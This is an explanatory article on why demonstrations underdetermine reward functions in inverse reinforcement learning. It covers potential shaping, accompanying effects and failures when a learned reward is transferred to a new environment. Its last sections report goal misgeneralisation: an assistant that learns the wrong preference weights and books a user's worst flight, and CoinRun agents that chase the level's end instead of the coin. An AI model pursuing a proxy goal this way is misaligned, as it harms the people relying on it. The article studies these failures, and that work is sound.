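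This result relies heavily on the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. If walking itself may be pleasant or tiring, the corridor has six unknown reward values but only three independent observations, so three values are free again. The data can sometimes provide evidence against the assumption. With a state-only reward in this corridor, the log-odds of moving right in the middle must equal the sum of the log-odds at the start and at the end, as they do for both walkers. If a walker broke this rule, only a reward that depends on the action could explain their choices.

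### Why the free values leave no trace

The free values correspond to a transformation that researchers in ordinary reinforcement learning already knew. Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, such as a small bonus for each step towards a goal. But if the agent gets a point for every step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect points for ever by walking back and forth instead of reaching the goal.

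Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of bonus that avoids this problem, now known as potential shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms are

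[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so do γ²Φ(s₂) and all the terms after it. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first part shrinks to nothing as n grows, so the total change is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. (If the process can stop, the potential has to be zero where it stops. Otherwise the leftover term would favour some endings over others.)

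In the corridor, suppose the middle has a potential of 4 and the other two states have a potential of 0. An agent that enters the middle gains 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. It loses 4 when it leaves one step later, and this loss is discounted to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the two cancel. Someone who looked only at the reward for entering the middle might conclude that the agent strongly prefers to be there, although it has no more reason to go there than before.

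Because the returns of all trajectories from a state change by the same amount, so do the values of all actions in that state: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The differences between action values stay the same, so a perfect optimiser keeps its best actions and a soft-optimal demonstrator keeps its choice frequencies. Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves the same freedom in the reward. If a learner replaces one value function v with another function w, the reward changes by the average over next states of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = v − w.

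Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes certain to preserve optimal behaviour without further assumptions about the environment. In a single known environment, many other changes leave a perfect optimiser's behaviour the same, including most changes to the reward of the corridor's middle state. But any such change alters how often a soft-optimal demonstrator makes mistakes. For rewards of the form R(s, a), the soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping.

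### Rewards that depend on the next state

Rewards that depend on the next state add another ambiguity. Suppose the coffee machine jams one time in ten. A customer who gets a reward of 10 for coffee and 0 for a jam expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from paying. A customer who gets 0 for coffee and 90 for a jam expects 0.1 × 90 = 9. Both pay equally often, so a learner cannot tell whether the customer wants the machine to work or to break.

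Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state. It moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. Rewards for impossible transitions can change freely because they don't affect the expectation. In a deterministic environment, S′-redistribution can change only the rewards for these impossible transitions. It disappears if the learner works with R(s, a), but only because averaging over next states has already removed the difference between the two customers.

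Skalse and colleagues then determine exactly which changes to the reward are undetectable for each kind of data, assuming an unlimited amount of it:

| What the learner knows | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The action values Q | S′-redistribution |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| A maximum-causal-entropy policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
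| Trajectories from either of these policies | The same, plus any change to transitions that the demonstrator can never reach |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same set of optimal actions in every state |
| Trajectories from such an optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in the states it visits |

The first row shows where the ambiguity from potential shaping arises. Shaping lowers every Q(s, a) by Φ(s), so someone who knew the action values could detect it. The demonstrator's choices depend only on differences between action values in the same state, so they don't reveal the shaping.

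The two soft-optimal models have the same entry because in both, the policy determines how much better each action is than the others. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the most frequent action is also the best one, so the learner can measure every other action against it. But when applied to the same data, the two models give different sets of candidate rewards, as with the two cafés, and only the freedom within each set is the same.

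The last two rows cover perfect optimisers. Outside the states an optimal demonstrator visits, the reward can be almost anything. The main restriction is that it must not give the demonstrator a reason to go there. For example, a learner could assign a huge reward to a room the demonstrator never enters, as long as stepping through the door carries a large enough penalty.

### The economists' version

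Economists studying dynamic discrete choice had proved the same result almost two decades before Cao and colleagues. A classic example from that field is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace a bus engine. In these models, the decision-maker optimises perfectly. The reward for each action has two parts, R(s, a) and a random shock ε(a) that the decision-maker sees before choosing but the researcher never sees. A shock might be a mechanic's day off or, for coffee, a bad night's sleep.

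Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The decision-maker takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). For Gumbel shocks of scale 1, the probability that action a comes out on top is exactly

exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

This is the soft-optimal policy with τ = 1. Kang proves that the values of future choices match too. If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best option is log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), which is the soft value in the maximum-causal-entropy model. The two models therefore predict the same behaviour for the same reward, so no record of states and actions can show which one is correct.

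The visitor's preference for the café with two drinks makes more sense in this version. Tastes vary from day to day, so the better of two drinks on a given day is on average better than a single drink, and the entropy bonus is the value of having that choice.

The two models still explain the person's choices differently. Suppose the customer who buys coffee on 73% of mornings is soft-optimal. In the usual machine learning account, the other 27% are lapses, and a helpful assistant might remind the customer to buy coffee. In the economists' account, the customer did not want coffee on those mornings and was right not to buy it. The learner infers the same R under both accounts, so it would need other evidence to decide whether the customer would welcome a reminder.

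Since the models are equivalent, they share the same ambiguity. Rust discussed the identification problem in a handbook chapter in 1994. Kang credits the result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two rewards lead to the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a potential term. To resolve the ambiguity, economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state in advance, such as the cost of a new engine. This makes the rest of the reward identifiable, but they cannot check the assumption from the choices alone.

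### Large state spaces and behaviour that never occurs

The results so far mostly concern problems with finitely many states and actions. Many real problems are continuous, such as steering a car, where the position and steering angle can take any value in a range. Recent work shows that the ambiguity has the same form in continuous problems.

Van der Laan and colleagues allow continuous states with a finite number of actions. They assume that the learner knows the discount factor γ and that no action's probability falls below some positive minimum. Two rewards then explain the same policy if and only if there is a function c such that they differ by c(s) minus γ times the expected value of c in the next state. This is Cao and colleagues' result with an integral in place of the sum.

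Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theorem to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. Their tasks have a fixed number of steps, and the reward may change from one step to the next. In this setting, potential shaping is the only ambiguity if the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every possible state. A learner that knows only the behaviour that actually occurs also cannot detect changes to the reward in situations with zero probability.

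Whatever its reward, a soft-optimal demonstrator takes every available action with some probability, so the only situations that never occur are those that the environment and starting point make unreachable. If no action can open a locked room, the learner cannot infer from the demonstrator's absence whether it would like to be inside. A perfect optimiser may also stay out of a room it could enter, because it prefers to be elsewhere.

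Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also apply the theorem to rewards that are weighted sums of features. A change in the weights is undetectable exactly when the resulting change in the reward consists of potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations that never occur. The true weights don't affect which changes are undetectable. A learner who knows the environment and the features can therefore work out, before observing the demonstrator, which combinations of weights it can never measure.

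Suppose a hiker walks from a village to a mountain hut by various routes. One feature is the total climb, which is larger on routes that go up and down. Another is the net gain in height, which counts each descent as negative. The net gain is a potential difference, so it adds up to the height of the hut above the village on every route. The learner can infer from the hiker's choices how much the hiker minds climbing, but any weight on net height, positive or negative, would fit those choices equally well.

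## Why an effect that always accompanies the goal cannot be separated from it

The learner cannot measure the difference between the coffee buyer's weight on coffee and their weight on noise, just as it cannot measure the hiker's weight on net height.

Let w_c be the weight on getting coffee and w_n the weight on hearing the noise. Pressing the button costs a coin, which counts as −1, and walking away is worth 0. The visit ends after this one choice, so the two options have these values:

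press: w_c + w_n − 1

leave: 0

Suppose the buyer is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1 and presses the button on 88% of mornings. The log-odds of pressing equal the difference in value between the options:

w_c + w_n − 1 = log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2

The two weights therefore add up to 3. The learner can infer nothing else about them, because all of the following buyers press on 88% of mornings:

| Weight on coffee | Weight on noise | What the buyer is like |
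|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Wants the coffee and is indifferent to the noise |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Likes both equally |
| 0 | 3 | Wants the noise and is indifferent to the coffee |
| 10 | −7 | Loves the coffee and hates the noise |
| −7 | 10 | Hates the coffee and loves the noise |

The last two rows show that the sign of each weight is ambiguous, as well as its size. One weight can be larger than the total if the other is negative, so the learner can't infer whether the buyer likes or dislikes the noise, and can infer only that the buyer likes at least one of the two.

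The lost coin is also an accompanying effect, because every purchase costs one coin. It adds no unknown weight here only because we assumed its value. Without that assumption, there would be three unknown weights and still only one equation.

### Features that agree on every option

The general argument takes one line of algebra. Let φ_c and φ_n be the features for coffee and noise. If they have the same value in every option open to the demonstrator, then

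w_cφ_c + w_nφ_n = (w_c + w_n)φ_c

Adding any number to w_c and subtracting it from w_n leaves the reward unchanged. Potential shaping relates different reward functions, whereas these weights give infinitely many ways to write the same one. Demonstrations therefore cannot determine the two weights separately under any model that derives behaviour from the reward, whether the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, soft-optimal or highly irrational, so a better theory of human error would not help.

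To see what would help, we can rewrite the reward in terms of the sum s = w_c + w_n and the difference d = w_c − w_n:

w_cφ_c + w_nφ_n = ½s(φ_c + φ_n) + ½d(φ_c − φ_n)

The second bracket is zero in every option, so d does not affect what the demonstrator does. The learner can find out about d only if some option contains more of one feature than of the other.

The problem also arises when the features are not equal. If the machine beeps twice for every cup, the learner can measure only w_c + 2w_n. If the machine hums all day, the buyer hears the hum whether or not they buy anything, so their choices contain no information about how much they mind it.

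To be inseparable from the goal, an effect has to accompany it at the same average rate in every option as the demonstrator sees it, but not in every outcome. Suppose the noise fails at random on one press in a hundred. The learner will occasionally observe coffee without noise. But the buyer cannot know in advance which presses will be silent, so pressing always offers one coffee and an average of 0.99 noises. The buyer's choices depend on w_c + 0.99w_n, and the learner again has one equation for two weights.

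The same algebra appears in research on robots that learn by imitation. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the cup or for a spot beside the bowl. Dai and colleagues represent what the robot learns as a matrix of weights W, which turns its observations into movements. If the observations always contain the same redundancy, there is a non-zero matrix V that produces no movement when applied to any of them, so W + V fits the demonstrations as well as W. They conclude that the robot will misread the demonstrations "regardless of how many demonstrations the human provides".

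Only an exact relationship between the observations leaves infinitely many solutions for the weights. Dai and colleagues state this for any non-zero correlation, which is too strong. If the bowl is usually but not always in the same place relative to the cup, the exceptions are enough, in principle, to determine the weights. The learner may need a great many demonstrations, but not a different kind of evidence.

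In practice, a learner can confuse the goal with an accompanying effect even when the two only nearly coincide. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested four models on a task in which a robot arm had to keep away from a laptop. A cup stood next to the laptop, and its position did not matter. Every correction the researchers supplied moved the arm away from both the laptop and the cup. None of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. All four assigned a high cost to the area where the two objects had originally stood.

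Ngui and colleagues also give the example of a preference that the cup stay away from the laptop. No correction of the arm can express this preference, because moving the arm does not change the distance between the two objects. Like the constant hum, that distance is the same in every option.

### Why more data do not change the learner's mind

More data improve the learner's estimate of the sum. If the buyer presses on 88 mornings out of 100, the estimate of w_c + w_n is 3, with a standard error of about 0.3. After 10,000 mornings, the standard error is about 0.03. As data accumulate, the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices under given weights, forms a narrower ridge around the line w_c + w_n = 3, but it remains flat along the ridge.

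Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a similar flatness in a robot that learns to carry a cup past a laptop. In their model, people attend to some features more than others during a demonstration. If a person pays no attention to the cup's distance from the laptop, every weight on that distance makes the demonstrations equally likely, so the robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the distance or neglected it. They add that people cannot teach a robot about a feature that stays constant throughout training.

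Merker and colleagues detect neglected features by looking for those that vary widely between demonstrations, reasoning that people keep a feature steady when they are trying to control it. This can work for the laptop, but it would not reveal the problem at the coffee machine. Coffee and noise always vary together, so their variation does not show which one the buyer is trying to get.

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get its updated beliefs, known as the posterior. The likelihood L depends only on s. If the prior treats s and d as independent, then

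p(s, d | data) ∝ L(s) p(s) p(d)

The factor p(d) comes through unchanged, however many mornings the learner observes.

Econometricians know this as a general feature of Bayesian analysis. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian can always analyse a model with unidentifiable parameters if the prior is a proper probability distribution, but that for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior.

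The assumption that s and d are independent matters. As Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show, data can change beliefs about an unidentifiable quantity if the prior connects it to an identifiable one. Suppose the learner's prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on 0. The result depends on how widely the learner expects each weight to vary:

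| Prior standard deviation (coffee, noise) | Belief about d before any data | Belief about d once s = 3 is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 ± 2.8 | 0 ± 2.8 |
| 2 and 1 | 0 ± 2.2 | 1.8 ± 1.8 |

In the first row, s and d are independent, and the learner learns nothing about d. In the second, under the learner's prior, people have stronger feelings about coffee than about noise, so it attributes 2.4 of the total to the coffee and 0.6 to the noise. This is learning in a sense, since the belief changed in response to data, but the data supplied only the total, and the prior determined how to divide it. Once the learner knows the total, observing more mornings does not change its belief.

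Algorithms that return a single pair of weights have a similar weakness. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives the rule that maximum-entropy methods use to fit a linear reward. The rule changes each weight in proportion to the gap between how much of that feature the demonstrator collected and how much the current weights predict. For coffee and noise the two gaps are always equal, so both weights change by the same amount at every step and d keeps its starting value.

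If both weights start at 0, the algorithm finishes at 1.5 and 1.5. If the weight on noise starts at 5 instead, it finishes with −1 for coffee and 4 for noise. Both pairs of weights predict that the buyer presses on 88% of mornings. A researcher who started from zero might report that the buyer likes coffee and noise equally, but the weights are equal only because they started equal.

### A reward that is known exactly but is still a total

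It might seem that a learner who removed all ambiguity from the reward itself would also find the weights, but it would not.

The economists' method of fixing one action's reward in advance shows why such an effect cannot be separated from the goal. In Kang's proof of this method, the policy and the fixed action's known reward together determine the value of every state. Subtracting the discounted future value from an action's value then gives that action's immediate reward.

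At the coffee machine, the fixed action is leaving, which has a reward of 0. The value of standing at the machine is −log 0.12 ≈ 2.12, and the value of pressing is 2.12 + log 0.88 ≈ 2. Nothing of value follows pressing, so its immediate reward is also 2. This gives the learner the reward for every state and action. But the 2 is the combined reward for the coffee, the noise and the coin, and the calculation doesn't determine how much each contributes.

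Results that use more than one environment can have the same limitation. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition under which two demonstrators with the same reward, in different environments, reveal that reward up to a constant. The version for rewards built from features applies only if the features are linearly independent, meaning that their weighted sum is zero for every state and action only when all the weights are zero. Coffee and noise are not linearly independent if they coincide everywhere, because weights of 1 and −1 then also give a sum of zero.

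A theorem in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows more directly how a reward can be unique while its weights are not. In a task without safety constraints, the theorem guarantees a unique reward if the features cannot be combined into any potential shaping except zero. The condition compares the ranks of matrices, and rank counts only independent columns. If a researcher added a noise feature that exactly copied the coffee feature, none of the ranks would change. The theorem would still guarantee a unique reward, even though infinitely many pairs of weights on the two features would produce it.

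### Effects that come after the goal

So far the coffee and the noise have arrived together. Suppose instead that the machine pours silently and, one step later, runs a noisy cleaning cycle that the buyer always hears. A reward for noise and a reward for coffee are now different functions, because they give reward at different times. They still explain the same behaviour, because potential shaping can turn one into the other.

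Take a demonstrator who gets a reward of 1 for the noise and nothing for the coffee. Give a potential of 1 to the state in which the buyer has just received the coffee, and a potential of 0 to all other states. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each transition gives the following rewards:

receiving the coffee: 0 + γ × 1 − 0 = γ

hearing the noise: 1 + γ × 0 − 1 = 0

A reward of 1 for the noise is therefore equivalent to a reward of γ for the coffee, because the noise is certain to follow once the buyer has the coffee, and it is worth γ at the moment of buying.

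With weights on both effects, pressing is worth w_c + γw_n − 1. If γ = 0.9, the buyer who presses on 88% of mornings has w_c + 0.9w_n = 3. A buyer who wants only the noise must then have a weight of 3.3 on it instead of 3. If the noise came ten steps after the coffee, that weight would have to be 8.6, because a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its full value. A delay changes the rate at which the learner can trade one weight for the other, but it does not help the learner separate the two weights.

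Fixing one action's reward in advance divides the credit between the coffee and the noise arbitrarily. A buyer who has just received the coffee can only wait while the machine cleans itself. If the researcher sets the reward for waiting to 0, the coffee gets all the credit and the noise gets none. Kang calls this kind of assumption a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. The assumption may be reasonable for describing the choice at the machine, but it is misleading to read the result as evidence that the buyer does not care about the noise.

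The equivalence also requires that the buyer always hear the noise after getting the coffee, whatever they do. If the buyer could walk out of earshot before the cleaning cycle, their choice to stay or leave would be evidence about whether they like the noise.

### Options that the demonstrator turned down

An effect may accompany the goal in everything the demonstrator does, but not in everything the demonstrator could have done. Suppose a second machine makes the same coffee silently for 2 coins. The buyer always uses the noisy machine for 1 coin, so coffee and noise still occur together in every demonstration. If the buyer is a perfect optimiser, however, the noisy machine must be worth at least as much as the quiet one:

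w_c + w_n − 1 ≥ w_c − 2

The weight on coffee cancels, which leaves w_n ≥ −1. The buyer may dislike the noise, but by no more than the extra coin the quiet machine costs. This rules out the buyer in the table with weights of 10 and −7, for whom the noisy machine is worth 2 and the quiet one 8.

This evidence is stronger when the quiet machine is cheaper. If the quiet machine costs p coins, turning it down shows that w_n ≥ 1 − p. At a price of 5 coins, this gives only w_n ≥ −4, so the buyer could dislike the noise quite strongly and still not pay to escape it. If both machines cost 1 coin, turning down the quiet one shows that the buyer does not dislike the noise.

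Turning down the quiet machine cannot show that the buyer is indifferent to the noise, because someone who loves the noise would turn it down too. Ruling out a love of the noise requires a different alternative. Suppose the buyer could listen to the noise for free by standing nearby while other people buy coffee, but pays for a cup instead. Then w_c + w_n − 1 ≥ w_n, so w_c ≥ 1, which means the coffee is worth at least the coin. If the two weights were also known to add up to 3, the two refusals together would imply that w_n lies between −1 and 2.

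People can infer preferences from choices in a similar way. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked participants to rank 47 choices made by other people according to how strongly each one suggested a preference for a particular item. The rankings agreed with the predictions of a model that infers preferences from choices. In such a model, the same choice can be strong or weak evidence of a preference, depending on what else the person could have chosen.

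What a refusal shows also depends on the behavioural model. A soft-optimal buyer would use the quiet machine now and then, and the learner could calculate the weight on noise from how often this happened:

log [π(noisy) / π(quiet)] = w_n + 1

Suppose the buyer has bought coffee 100 times and has never used the quiet machine. If the buyer were soft-optimal and w_n were below about 2.5, they would have used it at least once with probability at least 95%. A learner that assumes soft-optimal choice would therefore infer that the buyer really enjoys the noise, while one that assumes perfect optimality would infer only that the buyer doesn't mind it very much. The second inference seems more sensible for a person who settled on a machine long ago and no longer thinks about it, since soft-optimal choice makes every purchase a fresh decision.

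Whichever model the learner uses, a refusal is evidence about preferences only if the demonstrator knew about the option and could take it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives the example of a traveller who avoids a toll road. The traveller may be sensitive to the price, but may also have to reach a school by a deadline, have no access to a vehicle, lack information or be avoiding congestion. The traveller may even have used the road during a gap in the GPS record. The review warns that a sufficiently flexible reward can fit the data whichever of these six explanations is true.

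### The "fundamental problem" of inferring ends

Philosophers of action face the same difficulty in identifying which effects an agent intends. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) distinguishes causal inference, which identifies what an event brings about, from teleological inference, which identifies what an agent was acting for. In the paper's example, someone who puts a coin in a coffee machine gets an espresso, becomes one coin poorer, and uses up some water and electricity. An observer who knows that the coin caused all of these effects still does not know which one was the reason for putting it in.

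Compagno calls this the "fundamental problem" of teleological inference. All the effects of an action occur together, so even an observer who knew every causal relationship could not tell which effects the agent intended. We can ask whether the person would still put in coins if the machine wasted nothing, or if it made no coffee. Our answers (probably yes and definitely no) come from what we already know about people, not from a record of ordinary purchases, which does not include a machine that makes no coffee.

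Researchers who study causes have a similar problem. Education and salary may go together because family background affects both, in which case family background is a confounding cause. By analogy, Compagno uses the term confounding effects for effects that occur alongside the intended one and that an observer could mistake for it. He illustrates them with a simple causal model of sport:

practise sport → lose weight → be fit → live longer

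practise sport → win medals

Suppose an observer believes that someone practises sport in order to be fit. This could be wrong in three ways:

| Kind of confounding effect | Example | How the observer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Winning medals | The real aim is on a separate branch of the model |
| Mediating | Losing weight | The real aim comes earlier in the chain, and fitness merely follows from it |
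| Further | Living longer | The real aim comes later in the chain, and fitness merely leads to it |

In terms of rewards, all three are accompanying effects. If losing weight and winning medals come first, and each later link in the chain takes one more step, the value of practising sport is

w_medals + w_weight + γw_fit + γ²w_life − effort

How often the person practises is evidence about this total, not its parts. Compagno writes that the effects happen at the same time, although a longer life comes later than the exercise. This delay does not weaken his argument, because a reward of 1 for living longer is equivalent to a reward of γ for being fit or γ² for losing weight.

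The three kinds differ in how much we can learn from a refused option. Suppose the person could have lost the same amount of weight by dieting, with less effort, but chose sport. In Compagno's model, the diet would also have made the person fit and helped them live longer, because both follow from losing weight. The reward weights on losing weight, being fit and living longer therefore cancel, just as the weight on coffee did when the buyer turned down the quiet machine. Only the medals are left to make up for the extra effort, so if the person is a perfect optimiser, the medals must be worth at least that much to them, unless sport has some attraction that the model leaves out, such as the company of other people.

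This choice does not show whether the person cares about losing weight, being fit or living longer. To tell these apart, the learner would need to observe what the person does when one effect in the chain no longer leads to the next. Compagno proposes creating such situations by blocking individual effects.

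## What happens when the goal and its accompanying effect come apart

When a learner credits the wrong effect, the error may or may not matter, depending on how someone uses the learned reward. Under a test from Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result.

To put this formally, let f(R) be the data that a demonstrator with reward R would produce, and let g(R) be the answer that the user needs, such as the best policy for a robot. Even with unlimited data, the learner may end up with any reward that would have produced what it observed. The answer is therefore safe if, for any two rewards,

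f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

At the coffee machine, the data are the 88% of mornings on which the buyer presses the button, and they reveal only that the weights on coffee and noise add up to 3. Suppose the owner replaces the old machine with one that makes the noise but no coffee, or with one that makes coffee in silence. The price is still one coin. The same five buyers as before would press the button this often:

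| Weight on coffee | Weight on noise | Old machine | Noise only | Coffee only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 88% | 27% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 62% | 62% |
| 0 | 3 | 88% | 88% | 27% |
| 10 | −7 | 88% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| −7 | 10 | 88% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

All five rewards give the same forecast for the old machine, so mistakenly crediting the noise does no harm there. For the new machines, the forecasts range from almost never to almost always.

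The mistake also causes losses when a robot buys on someone's behalf. Suppose the buyer wants only the coffee, but the robot has learned weights of 0 for coffee and 3 for noise. This makes no difference at the old machine. But at the noise-only machine the robot wastes a coin every morning, and at the silent machine it leaves without buying coffee, even though buying is worth 2 more to the buyer than leaving.

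Every reward still predicts behavior correctly after a change of environment, as long as the two effects stay together. For example, if the old machine's price rises to two coins, pressing is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to each of the five buyers, and every reward correctly predicts that they will press on 73% of mornings.

### Using the reward where the learner found it

Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner stays in the same environment and the demonstrator is soft-optimal in the way the learner assumes, every reward that fits the policy ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. A robot that maximises the learned reward in that environment will therefore also maximise the true one.

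The guarantee is weaker if the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser. If it uses every optimal action, the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, but may rank the other policies differently. In the corridor, always walking right was compatible with any reward r in the middle from −9 to 1. Pacing between the start and the middle is better than standing still at the start if r is positive, and worse if r is negative. This matters if the robot's training stops before it finds the best policy, because the learned reward may then favour the worse of two imperfect policies. If the demonstrator doesn't use every optimal action, the learner may get the optimal policies wrong too, since a constant reward also fits the data and makes every policy optimal.

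Skalse and colleagues point out another exception. Rankings made without mistakes do not show how much better one outcome is than another. Someone who ranks coffee above tea and tea above nothing might or might not swap a certain tea for an even chance of coffee or nothing. A robot therefore can't use the ranking alone to choose between a reliable tea machine and an unreliable coffee machine.

### Using the reward somewhere else

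The guarantees disappear when the environment changes, even if no new states appear. Recall the machine that jams one time in ten. If a customer gets a reward of x for coffee and y for a jam, and the learner knows that paying is worth 9 on average, then

0.9x + 0.1y = 9

If a mechanic repairs the machine so that it jams only one time in a hundred, the value of paying becomes 0.99x + 0.01y, which could be any number. A customer with x = 10 and y = 0 values paying at 9.9 and keeps paying. A customer with x = −11 and y = 189 behaved identically before the repair, but now values paying at −9 and stops, because the machine no longer jams often enough to make up for the coffee.

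Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any true reward and any old and new transition probabilities. Whatever number we choose for each action in each state, some reward fits the old data exactly and has those numbers as its average immediate rewards in the new environment, wherever the transition probabilities have changed. As in the example, the proof uses two equations for each state and action, one for the old average and one for the new. They always have a common solution, because two different probability distributions can't be multiples of each other.

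Skalse and Abate show that a small change in the environment can cause a large error. They measure how differently two rewards rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the greatest possible difference. However small the change in transition probabilities, and even if it affects only one state, some rewards that fit the old data differ by 1 in the new environment.

Their example is a grid that wraps around at the edges. In the old environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work in the same way. In the new environment the agent always moves exactly where it intends. Two rewards can agree on the slippery floor and be opposites on the dry one. The following numbers have this property:

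| Direction of the actual move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right is worth 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and trying to go left is worth −1. Trying to go up or down is worth 0. On the dry floor there are no diagonal moves, so an agent with reward A goes right and an agent with reward B goes left.

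These are worst cases, and some require extreme rewards. If the mechanic had reduced the jams only from 10% to 9%, a customer whose value of paying fell from 9 to −9 would have to assign a reward of −171 to coffee and 1,629 to a jam. A learner that can rule out such rewards can also rule out large errors after small repairs.

A different discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose the machine makes its noise one step after the coffee, and γ = 0.9. A buyer with weights of −6 on coffee and 10 on noise values the two together at −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3, the same as a buyer who puts a weight of 3 on coffee and none on noise. If a robot uses these weights with a discount factor of 0.5, the total for the first buyer falls to −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, and the robot stops buying. The total for the second buyer stays at 3. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference between the two discount factors allows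 the maximum disagreement, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes next.

Restricting the possible rewards helps in some cases. If the reward cannot depend on the next state, the learner can no longer shift reward between coffee and jams, and the theorem about changed transition probabilities does not apply. Skalse and Abate warn that this is useful only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. The reward of a customer who cares whether coffee comes out does not, because it depends on the next state. They also warn that transfer may still fail for other reasons.

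A new environment may contain situations that the demonstrator could never reach, such as encountering a machine that makes only noise. Skalse and colleagues observe that the learned reward in those situations depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to choose some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. The theorems show that a harmful reward can fit the data, but not how often a real algorithm will choose one.

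### A reward that fits every choice and picks the wrong flight

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a small worked example of a harmful choice. Alice wants an assistant to book flights for her, and the assistant learns by watching her book two trips. It assumes that she scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. On both trips, the only non-stop flight is a night flight, and Alice takes it:

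| | Flight Alice chose | Flights she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| First trip | Cost 7, non-stop, night | Cost 4, one stop, night; cost 8, one stop, day |
| Second trip | Cost 8, non-stop, night | Cost 5, one stop, night; cost 7, one stop, day |

Each refusal gives an inequality. If c, s and n are the weights on cost, stops and night flights, they simplify to

s ≤ 3c, s ≤ n − c and s ≤ n + c

Alice's true weights are c = −1, s = −5 and n = −3. She dislikes spending money, stops and night flights, and her dislike of stops outweighs the other two. But c = 1, s = −5 and n = 2 also satisfy all three inequalities. An assistant that has learned these weights correctly counts stops against a flight, but it wrongly counts a high price and a night departure in the flight's favor. On a new list of flights, it books the one that ranks worst under her true weights.

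The assistant makes no errors on the two trips it has seen, so testing it on them would not reveal the problem. Testing it on a cheap non-stop daytime flight would, because the two sets of weights assign that flight different rewards.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on this kind of failure use a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In the original set-up the coin is always at the far right, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are the same event.

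Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this version with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. Once the agents were good at the game, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the goal it was rewarded for.

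These agents received the true reward throughout training and did not have to infer it from behaviour, so the experiments do not test inverse reinforcement learning. They do show the same ambiguity in a learned policy. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level, so the rewards do not distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues make this comparison themselves, using Amin and Singh's term "experimental unidentifiability".

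The researchers also trained agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was in a random place. When 2% of the levels were like this, the agents missed the coin much less often in the tests, and they improved further as the share rose. To distinguish missing the coin from plain incompetence, the researchers counted deaths and dead ends separately. They also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would bump into it by accident. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end got it slightly more often than that, so they had not learned to ignore it completely.

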